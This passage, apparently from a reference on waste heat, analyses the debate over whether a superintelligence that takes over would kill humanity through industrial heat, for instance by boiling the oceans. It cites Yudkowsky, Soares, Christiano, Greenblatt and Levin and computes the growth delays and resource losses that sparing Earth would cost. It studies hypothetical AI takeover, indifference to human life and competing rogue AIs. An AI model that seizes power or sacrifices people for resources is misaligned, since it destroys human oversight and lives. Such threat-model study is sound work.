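Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the growth would not be stopped in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building artificial superintelligence with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They describe a superintelligence whose industry boils the oceans. The heat would be a side effect of using as much energy as possible, so the superintelligence would not need to hate people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares assumes an AI that is indifferent to people and all other sentient life.

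The heat calculation supports part of this. An indifferent industry would have little reason of its own to stop before people died. Warming of 12 K would make large areas uninhabitable but would reduce the output of an ideal power plant with an 800 K heat source by only about 2.4%. Machines could also work at temperatures that would kill people.

However, boiling the oceans would take a large enough energy source as well as indifference. Solar panels on all land would add too little heat, so industry would need fusion, uranium from seawater or ordinary rock, or power beamed from space. Industry could make Earth deadly to people without any of these.

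The main dispute is about how much an AI would give up by sparing people. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people closer to 50% than 99%. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He agrees that growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, but he thinks keeping Earth livable would slow an AI by "more like a month than a year".

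The calculations in this reference can test that guess. To keep eventual warming from waste heat below 1 K, industry on Earth would have to stop growing at about 560 TW of new heat. That is three doublings earlier than if it had covered all land with solar panels before expanding into space, and almost eight earlier than if it had used fusion until its heat equalled absorbed sunlight.

| Doubling time | Delay, compared with panels on all land | Delay, compared with fusion up to absorbed sunlight |
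|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 8 years |
| 1 month | 3 months | 8 months |
| 10 days | 30 days | 78 days |

Christiano's figure of a one-month delay therefore fits a doubling time of ten days, but if industry doubled every year, the delay would be several years. These figures assume that industry in space grows as fast as industry on Earth and must start out just as large. Sending a smaller group of machines early could shorten the delay considerably. If factories in space grew more slowly than those on Earth, staying within Earth's limit would lengthen the delay.

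Even a delay of several years is tiny compared with the Sun's remaining life of about 5 billion years. A system that would eventually use all the Sun's output would lose between one part in 60 billion and one part in 600 million of that energy from the delays in the table. Letting Earth keep its sunlight would be a separate loss. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, puts it at 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, about the same as the loss from a delay of just over two years.

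Yudkowsky argues that the small size of this sacrifice does not show that an AI would make it, because the AI would also have to want the result. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77.18, and Arnault does not give that sum to everyone who asks.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a forum thread about the exchange, reports Christiano's view that AI could plausibly be somewhat kind to people, as people are to animals. A comment titled *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"* objects that caring slightly about something doesn't guarantee it a small share of one's resources, because people may spend a smaller fraction of their wealth on it as they get richer. The same page quotes Soares as saying that even at best, a rogue superintelligence would leave people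 in something like a zoo.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that industrial expansion might kill people by default, "perhaps due to boiling the oceans", if keeping them alive required a larger sacrifice than the AI was motivated to make. Heat calculations can roughly estimate one part of that sacrifice, but not the AI's motivation or what it would give up by leaving farmland, air and water alone.

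They also can't show whether the AI would have rivals. Without any, it would lose almost nothing by waiting three doublings, but a rival that started equal and kept growing would be eight times its size by then, and more than 200 times its size after eight doublings. A commenter in the thread on "nice" AIs expects such competition to erode very small amounts of caring in particular. The commenter would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate well enough to avoid ruining shared resources, but doubts whether they would learn in time.

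In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Greenblatt and thinks explosive industrial growth is unlikely to kill people merely by accident, because they would fight back. For them to die by accident, they would have to lose all their power almost at once. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. His objection is strong at yearly doubling, because people would have about five years before waste heat warmed land by 1 K. At ten-day doubling they would have 68 days, and resistance would have to succeed within about a month after that to prevent 6 K of warming.
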